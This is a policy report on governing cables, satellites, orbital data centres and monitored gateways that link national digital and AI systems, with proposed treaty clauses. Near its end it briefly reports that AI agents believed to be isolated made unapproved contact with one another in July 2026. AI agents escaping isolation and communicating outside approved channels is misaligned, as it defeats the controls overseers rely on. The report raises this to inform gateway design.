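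The ITU report attributes the lengthening delays mainly to regulation, because the number of repairs and the number of ships both stayed stable between 2012 and 2024. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same number of ships could be doing less work. Many of them date from the 1980s and 1990s, and the report says elsewhere that extra dry-dock maintenance makes ageing ships available for 15 to 20% less of the year. Britain gives repair ships permission in advance, which must help, but it also has repair ships nearby, at Portland on its south coast and at Brest across the Channel. Cable companies supplied much of the evidence, and they would benefit from lighter permitting whether or not regulation is the main cause of the delays.

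Ships are scarce in some places. About 70 vessels worldwide could repair a cable in 2025, but only 20 to 25 of them had maintenance contracts or long charters for repair work. The contracts listed in the report amount to 12 full-time ships in six zones where cable owners share the costs, and ten more under private agreements. Africa has one permanent repair ship, at Cape Town. If that ship were working off Mombasa when a cable broke near Dakar, it would have to sail more than 10,000 kilometres. A new ship costs between $100 million and $150 million. Fewer than 1,000 engineers are fully qualified to make the standard type of joint, and a replacement part can take over a year to arrive if no matching spare is in stock.

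### Who can prosecute a foreign ship

The 1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables makes it an offence to break a cable wilfully or through culpable negligence. It normally leaves the trial to the courts of the country where the ship is registered. Article 10 gives other parties' warships a limited power to demand a suspected ship's papers and write a report for use as evidence. The US Navy used this power in 1959, when it boarded the Soviet trawler Novorossiysk after several cables broke off Newfoundland. Article 10 is still the main protection for intercontinental cables, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Baltic Sea Cable-Cuts and Ship Interdiction*. Denmark and Sweden are parties to the convention but China is not, which mattered in November 2024 when a Chinese ship, the Yi Peng 3, came under suspicion for two cable breaks in the Baltic.

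UNCLOS covers cables beyond the continental shelf in four articles, of which the last three also apply in the EEZ:

- Article 112 gives every state the right to lay cables on the bed of the high seas.
- Article 113 requires each state to make it an offence for ships under its flag, and people under its jurisdiction, to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence.
- Article 114 makes an owner who damages someone else's cable while laying or repairing its own pay for the repair.
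- Article 115 entitles a shipowner to compensation for an anchor or net sacrificed to save a cable, if the ship took reasonable precautions beforehand.

Article 113 requires states to have a law, but not to prosecute anyone or set a serious penalty. Finland's act on cable protection provides only for a fine unless another law sets a harsher penalty.

The Eagle S case showed how much the rules leave to flag states. On 25 December 2024 the Cook Islands-flagged tanker dragged its anchor for about 90 kilometres and damaged five cables in Finland's exclusive economic zone, including Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. Finnish officials contacted the ship after the first break, and the crew told them, falsely, that both anchors were up and secure. The ship continued for more than three hours and damaged the other four cables. The officials then persuaded the crew to enter Finnish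 territorial waters, where armed units boarded the ship.

In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case against the captain and two officers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) traces the decision to Article 97 of UNCLOS, which allows only the flag state or the accused person's own state to prosecute after a collision or other "incident of navigation" outside territorial waters. The court decided that dragging an anchor over cables was such an incident, so only the Cook Islands, Georgia and India could prosecute.

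On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal unanimously disagreed. A summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, sets out its reasoning. Because the damage affected Finland, under ordinary principles of criminal law the offence took place there as well as on the ship. The flag state's jurisdiction did not exclude Finland's. Article 97 would have excluded it if it had applied, but the judges took "incident" to mean something accidental, like a collision. They thought the anchor might have fallen by accident, but that the hours of dragging after the crew's false answer could not have been accidental. They therefore ruled that Finland, where the consequences were extensive, had jurisdiction, and sent the case back for trial.

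The court's treatment of the drafting history may be the easiest part of the ruling to challenge. A 1956 commentary on an earlier convention gave cable damage as an example of an incident of navigation, and the judges simply held that this did not change their view. They may be right, since the drafters were probably thinking of ordinary accidents. But the ruling is not final, and an application for leave to appeal had gone to the Supreme Court by late October, according to Suomenmaa's *Hovin mukaan Suomella onkin toimivalta Eagle S -kaapelirikkoasiassa* (2026).

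Accounts of the prosecution's case also conflict. According to the CML CMI Database, prosecutors alleged intentional damage, but Lloyd's List reported after the first ruling that they had alleged only negligent maintenance of the anchor winch. This difference matters less to the appeal ruling than what the crew did after the call, which was the basis for the decision. All three men have left the country, The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* reports, and Finland may not get them back for a trial. Estlink 2's owners are claiming about €105 million from them, nearly half of it for lost income, but three ships' officers are unlikely to be able to pay that much.

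A second case has already gone further and led to two convictions. On 31 December 2025 the Fitburg, a cargo ship flagged in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, dragged its anchor chain for about 130 kilometres on its way from St Petersburg to Israel. Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the chain crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline outside Finnish territorial waters and damaged two telecoms cables. In November 2026 the Helsinki District Court found that the Russian captain and an Azerbaijani crew member had acted intentionally. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the crew member to two years and ten months, and ordered them to pay about €1.9 million in damages. Travel bans had kept both men in Finland. gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member for Baltic Sea Cable* (2026) reports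 that they contested Finland's jurisdiction and that the captain will appeal.

These rulings narrow the gap for crews who cut cables on purpose or carry on after a warning. Real accidents still fall under the flag state's jurisdiction, and officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas told The Record that their governments increasingly think accidents explain the breaks. A coastal state also has to bring the accused before a court. If the Eagle S had refused to enter territorial waters, Finland would have had to decide whether it could lawfully board a foreign ship in its EEZ. Longer sentences would not solve that problem, although Britain now wants prison terms for cable saboteurs, according to Euronews' *UK wants to jail undersea cable saboteurs. But will tougher laws work?* (2026).

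### The voluntary texts

Governments have responded to these weaknesses mainly with declarations, none of which is legally binding.

The United States, the European Union and about fifteen other governments, among them Japan, Singapore, Tonga and Tuvalu, issued the New York Joint Statement in September 2024. They asked governments to favour secure and verifiable suppliers, diverse routes and better protection. China and Russia did not endorse it, and neither the Cook Islands nor Saint Vincent and the Grenadines was among the original group.

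The Abuja and Porto declarations have wider participation. They came out of ITU and ICPC summits in February 2025 and February 2026, which both companies and governments attended. The Porto summit drew more than 350 people from over 70 countries and also endorsed the advisory body's recommendations. Chinese and British officials jointly led the working group on deployment and repair, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on permits and ships, though they agreed only to "encourage" measures.

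The newest text, *Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE)* (2026), is for defence ministries. Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF) published it on 30 May 2026, and 17 states have endorsed it. They offer to share information and technical knowledge, exchange emergency contact details, and support civilian agencies with ships, aircraft and underwater drones. Civilian authorities and private operators keep the main responsibility for building and repairing cables. The text does not name the endorsing states, and each may skip any activity.

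| Text | Participants | Main content | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Joint Statement (2024) | The US, the EU and allied or partner governments | Secure suppliers, diverse routes, protection | China, Russia and the flag states in the two Finnish cases |
| Abuja Declaration (2025) | Governments, companies and international bodies | Priorities for cooperation | Duties on any government |
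| Porto Declaration (2026) | The same kinds of participant, from over 70 countries | Public and private cooperation on resilience | Duties on any government |
| GUIDE (2026) | 17 defence establishments | Information-sharing and military support | Civilian regulators and cable owners |

Diplomats who work on AI have mostly left cables to these separate meetings. In July 2026, AI and cables had separate meetings in Geneva. The cable advisory body held its final meeting three days after the first UN-mandated Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended, according to ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026). In September, as world leaders gathered at the UN General Assembly, *The UN’s AI Agenda Must Prioritize Undersea Cables* (Munga, 2026) argued that a serious discussion of AI must also deal with the vulnerability of the cables it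 runs on.

Munga's argument is strong where governments promise access to compute abroad, because a country with one unreliable cable may be unable to use that compute. The Pax Silica declaration mentions fibre-optic cables but does not require its signatories to protect or repair them. This is no reason to delay cable rules until there is an AI treaty, since hospitals and banks need cables whether or not they use AI. A separate cable agreement would be easier to negotiate and could include states that disagree about chips.

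### Terms for a binding agreement

An agreement should start with permits, because changing them costs little. Singapore has cut its repair approvals from a week to between three and five working days, and Malaysia permanently exempts foreign cable ships from its rule reserving coastal work for national vessels. A clause could combine such practices:

> Each party shall decide on a repair application within three working days. If it does not, the repair may proceed. Ships and crews on the parties' approved list may enter, work and bring in spare parts without further permits or duties. Beyond its territorial sea, a party may ask for notice of a repair but shall not require a permit.

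Navies would resist automatic approval near submarine routes or military bases. Agreeing in advance on a short list of closed areas would be better than letting each government invoke security when a cable breaks. The parties should also publish how long every permit took, since the current averages don't show which government caused a delay.

The second term would be a shared repair ship. The example below assumes that ten members on the West African coast borrow the full purchase price at 5% interest and repay it over 15 years. It also assumes that they spend $10 million a year on crew, fuel, port fees and spares, and receive no fees from cable owners. Only the purchase price comes from the ITU report.

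| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | $100 million ship | $150 million ship |
|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 9.63 | 14.45 |
| Running costs | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Total | 19.63 | 24.45 |
| Each of ten members, in equal shares | 1.96 | 2.45 |

Equal shares would be hard on the smallest states, so the members could divide half the cost equally and the other half by each country's share of the group's international data capacity. With the cheaper ship, a country with 1% of the capacity would then pay about $1.1 million a year, and one with 40% would pay about $4.9 million.

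If the ship did ten repairs a year, each would cost about $2 million to $2.4 million. The Fitburg damages, €1.9 million for two telecoms cables, suggest that an ordinary repair costs less, so members would be paying extra for speed. A ship travelling at 12 knots could reach Abidjan in about four days from Dakar, compared with about nine from Cape Town. Members could reduce their costs by charging cable owners for each job or by contracting an existing ship for half the year, as some maintenance zones do.

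The 15-year commitment matters more than the exact price. Shipowners in the Yokohama Zone could borrow cheaply for new ships when their contracts ran for 15 years. After the term fell to five years, lenders became reluctant to lend and owners kept their old ships in service.

The members would also need a rule for which cable to repair first. The ship should go first to the member that has lost the largest share of its capacity, because a country that has lost its only cable is worse off than one that has lost one of ten. Commercial operators, by contrast, tend to serve the busiest routes. A satellite link might keep emergency services connected in the meantime, though it could not replace a modern cable. The members should also arrange to borrow another group's ship when their own is busy. When every ship in the South-East Asian and Indian Ocean zone was busy in 2013, the Yokohama Zone lent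 one of its own. According to the ITU report, such loans typically save 10 to 14 days.

Incident reports can prevent further damage. Four of the five Eagle S breaks happened after officials had already contacted the ship. The agreement could require an operator to report a sudden loss of service to its government within 30 minutes, and the government to alert neighbouring parties within another 30. These governments would compare the time and place of the fault with ships' tracks and contact any vessel nearby. Afloat's *Ireland and UK Introduce New Subsea Cable Security Protocol* reports that Britain and Ireland have adopted a reporting protocol and tested their response in a joint exercise. The first alert should include only what happened and where, because an early accusation of sabotage would be difficult to withdraw.

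Jurisdiction is the hardest term to agree. Article 311 of UNCLOS allows some of its parties to change its rules among themselves if they respect the convention's basic purpose and other states' rights. A group could use that freedom to agree:

> If a ship flying a party's flag damages a cable that lands in another party's territory, the other party may prosecute those responsible, even if the damage began as an accident. It may ask the flag state for consent to board the ship outside territorial waters. If the flag state does not answer within four hours, it has consented.

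Flag states have accepted similar terms before. A 2005 protocol on crimes at sea lets a party declare in advance that its failure to answer a request within four hours counts as consent to boarding. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, the Fitburg's flag state, signed a boarding agreement with the United States in 2010, though it covers only suspected shipments related to weapons of mass destruction.

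Article 97 also protects the right of a crew member's home state to prosecute, and a home state outside the agreement might object that the members had given away its right. The clause would not cover ships whose flag states refuse to join. Members could inspect those ships more often in port and require proof of insurance against cable damage, which would give shipowners a reason to choose a participating flag. These measures would not affect a tanker that avoids members' ports, but the Fitburg was on its way to Israel, which could be a member.

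### Excluding suppliers

The fifth term, supplier security, could split the group before it starts on the other four. On 25 June 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, voted to require licences for operators of the equipment that connects subsea cables to American land networks. It also moved to bar such equipment if it comes from China or any other country it considers a foreign adversary. Companies that meet strict security standards would get faster approval. China demanded that Washington withdraw the measures, according to *The new geopolitics of undersea data cables* (Specht, 2026).

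Security concerns about foreign suppliers are reasonable at the landing station, where equipment controls the light signals. A supplier with remote access for maintenance might be able to shut down a link or learn about its traffic. Encryption can hide the content of messages but can't prevent a shutdown. The case against a foreign supplier is weaker for the cable on the seabed, which is mostly glass, steel and plastic with an amplifier every 50 to 100 kilometres. The US government has published no proof that a Chinese manufacturer has used a cable to spy. The best-documented tapping was by British and American agencies. Edward Snowden's documents showed in 2013 that they were collecting traffic from cables, often with the operators' help. Where a cable lands and who operates it may therefore matter more to its security than who made it.

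Excluding China from cable projects has already changed where cables land and who builds them. Google and Facebook planned a cable from Los Angeles to Hong Kong, but American officials opposed the Hong Kong connection in 2020, and the companies opened only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines. On the route from South-East Asia to Europe, the American company SubCom won the SeaMeWe-6 contract after the American government campaigned against its Chinese competitor, HMN Tech. Two Chinese telecoms companies then left the project. If China's companies respond by building parallel systems, the world may gain some spare cables, but each side's traffic will depend more heavily on its own cables.

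Ruling out HMN Tech also reduces the manufacturing capacity available to a buyer. SubCom, HMN Tech, France's Alcatel Submarine Networks and Japan's NEC make more than 95% of the world's cable systems, so the buyer has three large suppliers left, and their factories already have backlogs. Countries depend on each other even more for repairs. The Yokohama Zone relies on ships from Chinese, Japanese and South Korean companies, so extending the ban to Chinese repair ships would weaken a system that also serves American allies.

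A narrower rule would keep most of the security benefit:

> A party may refuse landing-station equipment or remote-management software that fails a published security test. It shall apply the same test to every supplier and give reasons for any refusal. It shall not refuse a repair solely because of the ship's nationality or the cable's maker.

The United States would probably reject the requirement to treat every supplier alike, since its new rule bars equipment by country. China would object to letting a rival's officials fail Chinese products. The other members could still adopt the clause among themselves, or leave supplier choice to national law and sign the rest. The second option probably suits a group that wants repair ships working soon, because a repair clause that covers cables from every manufacturer will help members even while they disagree about whose cables to buy next.

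## Writing rules for satellite networks

Binding rules already cover a satellite's radio frequencies, which state must supervise it, and the damage it causes. They do not require an operator to keep serving a country that depends on its service. This gap matters most when cables fail, although satellites can carry only a small part of a cable's traffic.

### What a satellite link can replace

EllaLink, the cable between Fortaleza in Brazil and Portugal, has a design capacity of about 100 terabits per second. Starlink's current satellites handle about 96 gigabits per second each, so matching the cable would take more than 1,000 of them within reach of the same coast. A satellite 550 kilometres up can serve users within about 940 kilometres, an area of roughly 0.5% of the Earth's surface. If Starlink's 10,000 satellites covered the Earth evenly, about 54 would be within reach of Fortaleza at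 any moment, with a combined capacity of around 5 terabits per second. The capacity available to Fortaleza would be lower still, because older satellites carry less and all 54 would also serve other customers.

SpaceX is designing its next satellites to carry about a terabit per second each, which would narrow the gap with subsea cables. But some newer Atlantic cables carry three or four times as much as EllaLink.

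Whether an AI task can continue after a cable break therefore depends on how much data it sends. Suppose a region has one gigabit per second of satellite capacity left. At 10 kilobytes of text for each chatbot request and answer, the link could carry 12,500 exchanges every second, so the clerk could still get a summary of the leaflet. Copying a petabyte of training data over the same link would take 93 days, compared with 80 seconds on an otherwise empty EllaLink. Satellites also need a ground station to connect to the internet. If that station depends on the broken cable, the operator must pass the traffic between satellites to a station in another country.

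### From national licence to paying customer

A satellite operator first seeks approval from its own government. In January 2026 the FCC let SpaceX add 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000. Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites* (2026) reports that half must be in operation by 1 December 2028 and the rest by December 2031. The FCC (2026) also required the satellites' orbits to stay within the tolerances in two ITU resolutions.

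The government, rather than the company, then files the system with the ITU. The ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems* outlines the procedure:

- **Advance publication:** the government describes the planned system so that others can see whether it might interfere with theirs.
- **Coordination:** governments negotiate over possible interference. Earlier filings generally have priority, so a latecomer may have to design around them.
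- **Notification:** the government submits the final frequencies and orbits, and ITU staff check them against the Radio Regulations.
- **Recording:** the ITU enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register, which gives them international recognition.

Early filings are valuable, and governments have filed for far more satellites than anyone might launch. Rwanda filed for over 300,000 in 2021 on behalf of a start-up, and China filed for almost 200,000 in December 2025. The ITU began charging extra fees for large filings in January 2026. It cannot fine an operator or switch off a satellite, so it depends on governments to control their own companies.

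An entry in the register does not give the operator the right to sell service in any country. Under Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, a user's terminal needs a licence from the government of the territory where it transmits. Iran complained that Starlink was operating there without permission. In 2023 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board agreed and asked the United States and Norway, the governments responsible for the relevant filing, to stop the unauthorised service, but smuggled terminals kept working.

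Governments will take up unauthorised terminals at the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027, under agenda item 1.5. Watson, in *New research notes added to WRC-27 dossier*, calls this probably the most contentious of the items on fixed and broadcasting satellites, because operators such as Starlink want broad access. Before the 2023 conference, the RCC, a regional group of mostly ex-Soviet communications authorities, had raised the related question of what say a state should have over whether a constellation's service area includes its territory.

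A stricter rule on unauthorised service would help governments control communications on their territory, including governments that cut off the internet during protests. It would also require operators to be able to disable terminals by location. Countries that depend on Starlink fear that ability, so the rule must be paired with one on when operators may not disable terminals.

### Deadlines for 1,000 satellites

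The ITU sets deadlines to stop governments from reserving frequencies for constellations that never fly. An operator has seven years from the date the ITU receives its filing to put one satellite into one of the planned orbits, according to an FCC summary of the technical studies behind the rule. It must then deploy 10% of the constellation within two more years, 50% within five and all of it within seven. For a constellation of 1,000 satellites filed on 1 January 2027, the dates would be:

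| Deadline | Years after filing | Satellites required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2034 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 January 2036 | 9 | 100 |
| 1 January 2039 | 12 | 500 |
| 1 January 2041 | 14 | 1,000 |

An operator that falls behind keeps rights in proportion to the number of satellites it has launched, as SpaceNews explained when governments adopted the rule in 2019. For example, an operator with only 60 satellites in 2036 could keep a constellation of 600, and one with 400 in 2039 could keep 800.

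These deadlines are still current. The 2023 conference revised Resolution 35, which contains them, by adding rules for constellations that shrink after meeting the last deadline. The ITU gave the same percentages and periods in October 2026. The deadlines apply only in specified frequency bands and services, and a national licence can set stricter ones, such as SpaceX's 2028 and 2031 deadlines.

The next chance to change the deadlines is the 2027 conference, which the ITU (2025) has scheduled, together with a preparatory assembly, in Shanghai between 11 October and 12 November. About 80% of the agenda concerns satellites and similar systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *ITU Secretary-General* (2026). None of the specific items in the ITU's *Agenda for the 2027 world radiocommunication conference* (2023) is about the deadlines. An amendment could come in through item 7, a standing item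 on filing procedures, but in April 2026 an ITU preparatory page still listed the topics under it as "yet to be identified". The Luxembourg satellite operator SES calls this delay unprecedented in *WRC-27 Agenda Item 7* and asks for no more than six topics. SES has an interest in limiting new rules, but a major change to the deadlines in 2027 still looks unlikely, so anyone planning a shared constellation should assume the present timetable.

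### Which state answers for a private satellite

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is internationally responsible for its companies' activities in space as well as its own. Private operators need the state's "authorization and continuing supervision". Few other treaties hold governments so directly responsible for private business. The treaty binds more than 110 states, including the United States, China and Russia.

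A separate 1972 convention makes the "launching state" liable for damage caused by a space object. The term covers any state that launches the object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or facility for it. One satellite can therefore have several launching states, and the victim's government may claim the full amount from any of them. The claimant has to prove fault for damage to another satellite, but not for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight.

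In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. Collisions in orbit have been harder to settle, because fault is difficult to prove when no traffic rule determines who should have moved. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite collided with a working one owned by the American company Iridium, and neither government brought a claim under the convention.

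The convention covers death, injury and damage to property, so a country whose hospitals lost their connection because an operator turned off the service would probably have no claim.

### Sharing one system: Intelsat

Eleven countries set up Intelsat on an interim basis in August 1964. From 1965, its first satellite, Early Bird, could carry 240 telephone calls across the Atlantic. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and owned 61% of it, which other members resented. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 reduced American control.

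The governments signed a treaty on Intelsat's purposes and institutions. Each government, or a telecoms company it chose, also signed an operating agreement on finance. Intelsat adjusted each investor's share to match its use of the satellites. An investor responsible for 10% of the use supplied 10% of the capital and cast 10% of the votes on the board. No investor could cast more than 40%. If the board could not agree unanimously, a major decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. The largest users had most of the influence, but many small ones acting together could overrule them.

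Intelsat worked because its owners were also its customers. Most were national telephone monopolies, so they could guarantee traffic for satellites that few countries could afford alone. A small country could buy a share and build one ground station instead of paying for a whole system. Members also had to consult Intelsat before using a rival international system, to avoid causing Intelsat serious economic harm. The Soviet Union stayed out and led the creation of a separate organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

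Competition removed most of these advantages. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international satellites were in the American national interest. The private company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988, the year the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened. With more than 140 members by the end of the 1990s, Intelsat made commercial decisions slowly. Its competitors complained that it had legal immunities and that its owners also controlled access to their national markets. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that could restrict Intelsat's American business unless it privatised.

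In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a private company. They kept a small intergovernmental body to check that the company continued to serve poor and thinly connected countries. SES bought the company in 2025.

A group could copy Intelsat's voting formula for any costly system that its members use regularly. Intelsat's members also had a duty to protect the system from competitors. They accepted it when they had no alternative to Intelsat, but it became a burden once other systems were available.

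### Linking separate systems: Cospas-Sarsat

In November 1979, agencies from the United States, Canada, France and the Soviet Union agreed to make their planned rescue satellites compatible. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan a month later, but the project continued. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982. That September it picked up a distress signal from a light aircraft that had crashed in British Columbia, and rescuers reached the three people on board.

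In the system, called Cospas-Sarsat from its Russian and English names, a beacon on a ship or aircraft sends a distress signal. A passing satellite relays the signal to a ground station, which can calculate the beacon's position from the shift in the signal's frequency as the satellite moves. A control centre then alerts the rescue service responsible for that area. Because both sides used the same signal formats, a Soviet satellite could detect a Canadian beacon and relay its signal to an American ground station.

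The four governments turned the arrangement into a binding treaty in 1988. Each pays for its own equipment, and no money passes between them. Distress alerts are free to every country. Other states can take part as ground station operators or users without becoming full parties. The system has helped rescue more than 60,000 people.

The partners had to agree on very little. They did not share ownership or a budget, and the content of a distress call had no military value. Each additional satellite, whichever country owned it, shortened the wait for a signal to be picked up. If one side had left, the other would still have had a working system, so neither had much reason to threaten to leave. A general communications network would be harder to link this way because its traffic could be secret or commercially valuable.

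### What a smaller group could add

At the ITU's conference in Doha in November 2026, 179 states agreed to make cables, land networks and satellites more resilient. Their methods are mainly cooperation, research, technical help and sharing good practice (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*), none of which guarantees service to anyone.

Ukraine's experience shows why a promise not to cut service would matter. Starlink arrived within days of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine's army came to depend on it. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Reuters had also reported that American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting Ukraine off while pressing for a minerals deal, which Musk denied.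 Such a promise would not have prevented the software failure that took down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, including on the front line.

Existing law gives governments wide freedom to interrupt service. Article 35 of the ITU's constitution lets a member suspend international telecommunications if it notifies the others. A group could give up part of that freedom among its members:

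> A party shall not cut or reduce satellite service to another party's government, hospitals or emergency services, or let an operator it licenses do so, without giving 30 days' notice and reasons. The operator may act at once to stop harmful interference, protect its satellites or disable a terminal at the request of the government it serves.

The last exception is for stolen and captured terminals. A supervising state could put the clause into the operator's licence under the authority Article VI already requires it to exercise. But the United States licenses Starlink and would be giving up a means of pressure. Without the United States, the other members could make continuity a condition of their own service licences. SpaceX could refuse those terms in one small country, but would lose more by refusing them in a large group of countries.

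The European Union is building IRIS², an alternative to Starlink, under a binding 2023 regulation. In December 2024, the European Commission signed a 12-year contract with a consortium led by SES, Eutelsat and Hispasat. The cost is about €10.6 billion, most of it public money, and full service was originally due in 2030. The contract gives the EU a say over who receives service and when, which it lacks with Starlink. But IRIS² will have far fewer satellites, so it will benefit governments more than households.

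Europe also has OneWeb, Eutelsat's existing constellation. IE University attributes a €1.35 billion capital injection into Eutelsat to the French government, although other shareholders provided part of it.

Countries outside the EU may find IRIS² less attractive. *Digital connectivity in the European tech business offer* (Muscat, Teevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's proposed fund for work abroad would explicitly favour European providers. A partner in Africa or Latin America would then probably be a customer, whereas in Intelsat it could have been an owner with votes.

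A smaller group could start by pooling capacity on satellites already in orbit. The EU did this in January 2026 with GOVSATCOM, which combines eight satellites from five member states for government use. Suppose ten countries each need two gigabits per second for essential services when their cables fail. They would have to buy 20 if they bought separately, but could share six if they expected no more than three to lose their cables at once. Six would be too little if one earthquake or war cut off five of them, so the group should include countries on different cable routes. Intelsat's formula would not suit such a reserve, because a country whose cables never failed would pay nothing. Members should pay according to how much capacity they may claim.

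Collision data suits the Cospas-Sarsat approach. China told the United Nations in 2021 that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites. In December 2025 SpaceX said that a satellite newly launched by a Chinese rocket had passed about 200 metres from one of its own without coordination. Each side needs the other's planned movements, because a forecast based on a satellite's present orbit is useless if that satellite is about to change course. Members could exchange positions and planned manoeuvres in a common format, keep a contact on duty at all hours and agree which satellite moves first. Military satellites would be an exception, but members could still send a warning to move without identifying the satellite at risk.

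### Data centres in orbit

In 2025 Chinese and American organisations ran or planned small experiments with computing in orbit. In May Chinese organisations launched the first 12 satellites of a planned computing constellation of 2,800. The American start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 into orbit that November, and Google announced plans for two test satellites carrying its own AI chips.

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch a much larger system of up to a million data-centre satellites (FCC, 2026). In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), the company presents them as a way to meet demand for AI computing with abundant solar power and cooling by radiation. The FCC approved the plan, now called Starmind, on 25 November. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes satellites measuring 70 to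 75 metres and notes that orbit would avoid physical and regulatory limits on the ground.

Computing in orbit needs no cooling water, but a satellite can lose heat only by radiation. A flat panel at 60°C radiates roughly 1.25 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides. Cooling 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use 10 megawatts, would therefore take about 8,000 square metres of radiator, a little more than the area of a football pitch.

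The licence follows the ITU's pattern of deadlines, counted from the date of approval. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 would mean launching an average of 365 satellites a day for three years, not counting replacements. SpaceX seems unlikely to complete the full constellation on that schedule, but even 1% of it would be as large as Starlink is now.

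The existing rules also fail to cover parts of Starmind. Its satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use radio only for backup and emergency control, according to CircleID. The ITU's Radio Regulations do not cover laser light, so international coordination will apply only to the backup link. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the FCC considers effects on astronomy and the environment to be outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency can consider them. If the society is right, the United States has authorised the satellites without arranging to supervise some of their main effects, which fits poorly with Article VI.

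The responsible state is clear for Starmind because an American company will operate the satellites under an American licence. Other projects could involve more governments. Suppose an Emirati company buys a data-centre satellite, an Indian rocket launches it from India, the United Arab Emirates registers it, and a Brazilian company rents its chips.

| Question | State that answers |
|---|---|
| Who must authorise and supervise the satellite? | The United Arab Emirates |
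| Whose law applies on board? | The United Arab Emirates, as the state of registry |
| Who pays if debris hits a house in Argentina? | The Emirates or India, for the full amount, without proof of fault |
| Who pays if it hits another satellite? | The Emirates or India, if the responsible party was at fault |
| Who decides whether the Brazilian company may rent the chips? | The Emirates and Brazil, under their own laws; the space treaties have no rule on this |

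The last row matters most for an agreement on compute. A company could register its satellites in a country with few rules on AI, much as shipowners choose a convenient flag. American export rules do not treat sending an item into space as an export, so a restriction on moving chips across borders would not cover chips launched on satellites, and the agreement would again need to control remote access.

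Inspectors could not visit such a data centre, but its owner could not hide it easily either, because governments and amateurs track satellites from the ground. The best time to count the chips would be before launch. What they compute afterwards would be as hard to check as in a building, and no one could add a monitoring device later. A compute agreement should therefore include a clause on orbit from the start:

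> A party shall apply its rules on chips, training runs and customers to every data-centre satellite that it registers or licenses. It shall let inspectors record the chips before launch. It shall not launch or provide ground links for a data-centre satellite from outside the group unless the responsible state accepts the same rules.

The final sentence would discourage companies from registering elsewhere to avoid the rules, but only if the group included most of the states with large rockets. China and the United States together carry out the great majority of launches, and either could keep a data centre in orbit on its own.

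## Connecting national digital systems under monitoring

Cables and satellites carry whatever the computers at each end send. A government that runs its own health records, identity register or AI service must therefore decide separately which foreign requests its system will answer. A monitored gateway is a connection between two systems where both sides identify, filter and record traffic under agreed rules. Governments already run links with many of these features for administrative records, military networks and bank data. An AI agreement could reuse most of the parts, although their designers did not have AI in mind.

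In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, Belli (2026) treats interoperability, the ability of separate systems to work together, as one of three pillars of AI sovereignty. A gateway can provide interoperability without opening the whole system.

### Records, questions and actions

If Brazil and Portugal connected their public health services, a doctor in Fortaleza treating a Portuguese tourist could request the tourist's vaccination record. The request and the answer would have fixed fields, such as patient number, vaccine and date, so software could check that no other data was sent.

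A call to an AI model is harder to check because both the question and the answer are free text. If the doctor asks a model in Lisbon which drugs might interact, the filter has to check both. The risk may also depend on who is asking, since a question that is routine from a poisons centre may be alarming from an unknown company. Anyone who reads the exchange may learn about a patient.

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, often by operating other software. A Brazilian agent might find a specialist in Lisbon, book an appointment and pay the deposit. Each step can look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful, as when an agent fills a specialist's calendar by making a hundred bookings under different names. In July 2026, AI agents that people thought were isolated made unapproved contact with one another, so drafters should not assume that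 an agent will use only the route provided for it.

| Type of link | What a filter can check | Main risk | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether a message contains only the agreed fields | Someone copies a whole register | One record per request, with a daily cap |
| Call to an AI model | The likely meaning of the question and the answer | Harmful instructions, or leaks of confidential text | Named services and approved organisations |
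| Action by an AI agent | Whether the action is on a permitted list | Real effects, repeated at high speed | Spending caps, and human approval for anything irreversible |

An agreement should grant data links, model calls and agents as separate permissions. The group could open the data link first and add model calls, then agents, once it had some experience of how often the filters fail.

### The design, step by step

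Brazil and Portugal would each run a gateway, so that neither had to trust the other's filter. They would then settle seven matters:

1. They list the exchanges that may cross. Each gateway stops everything else.
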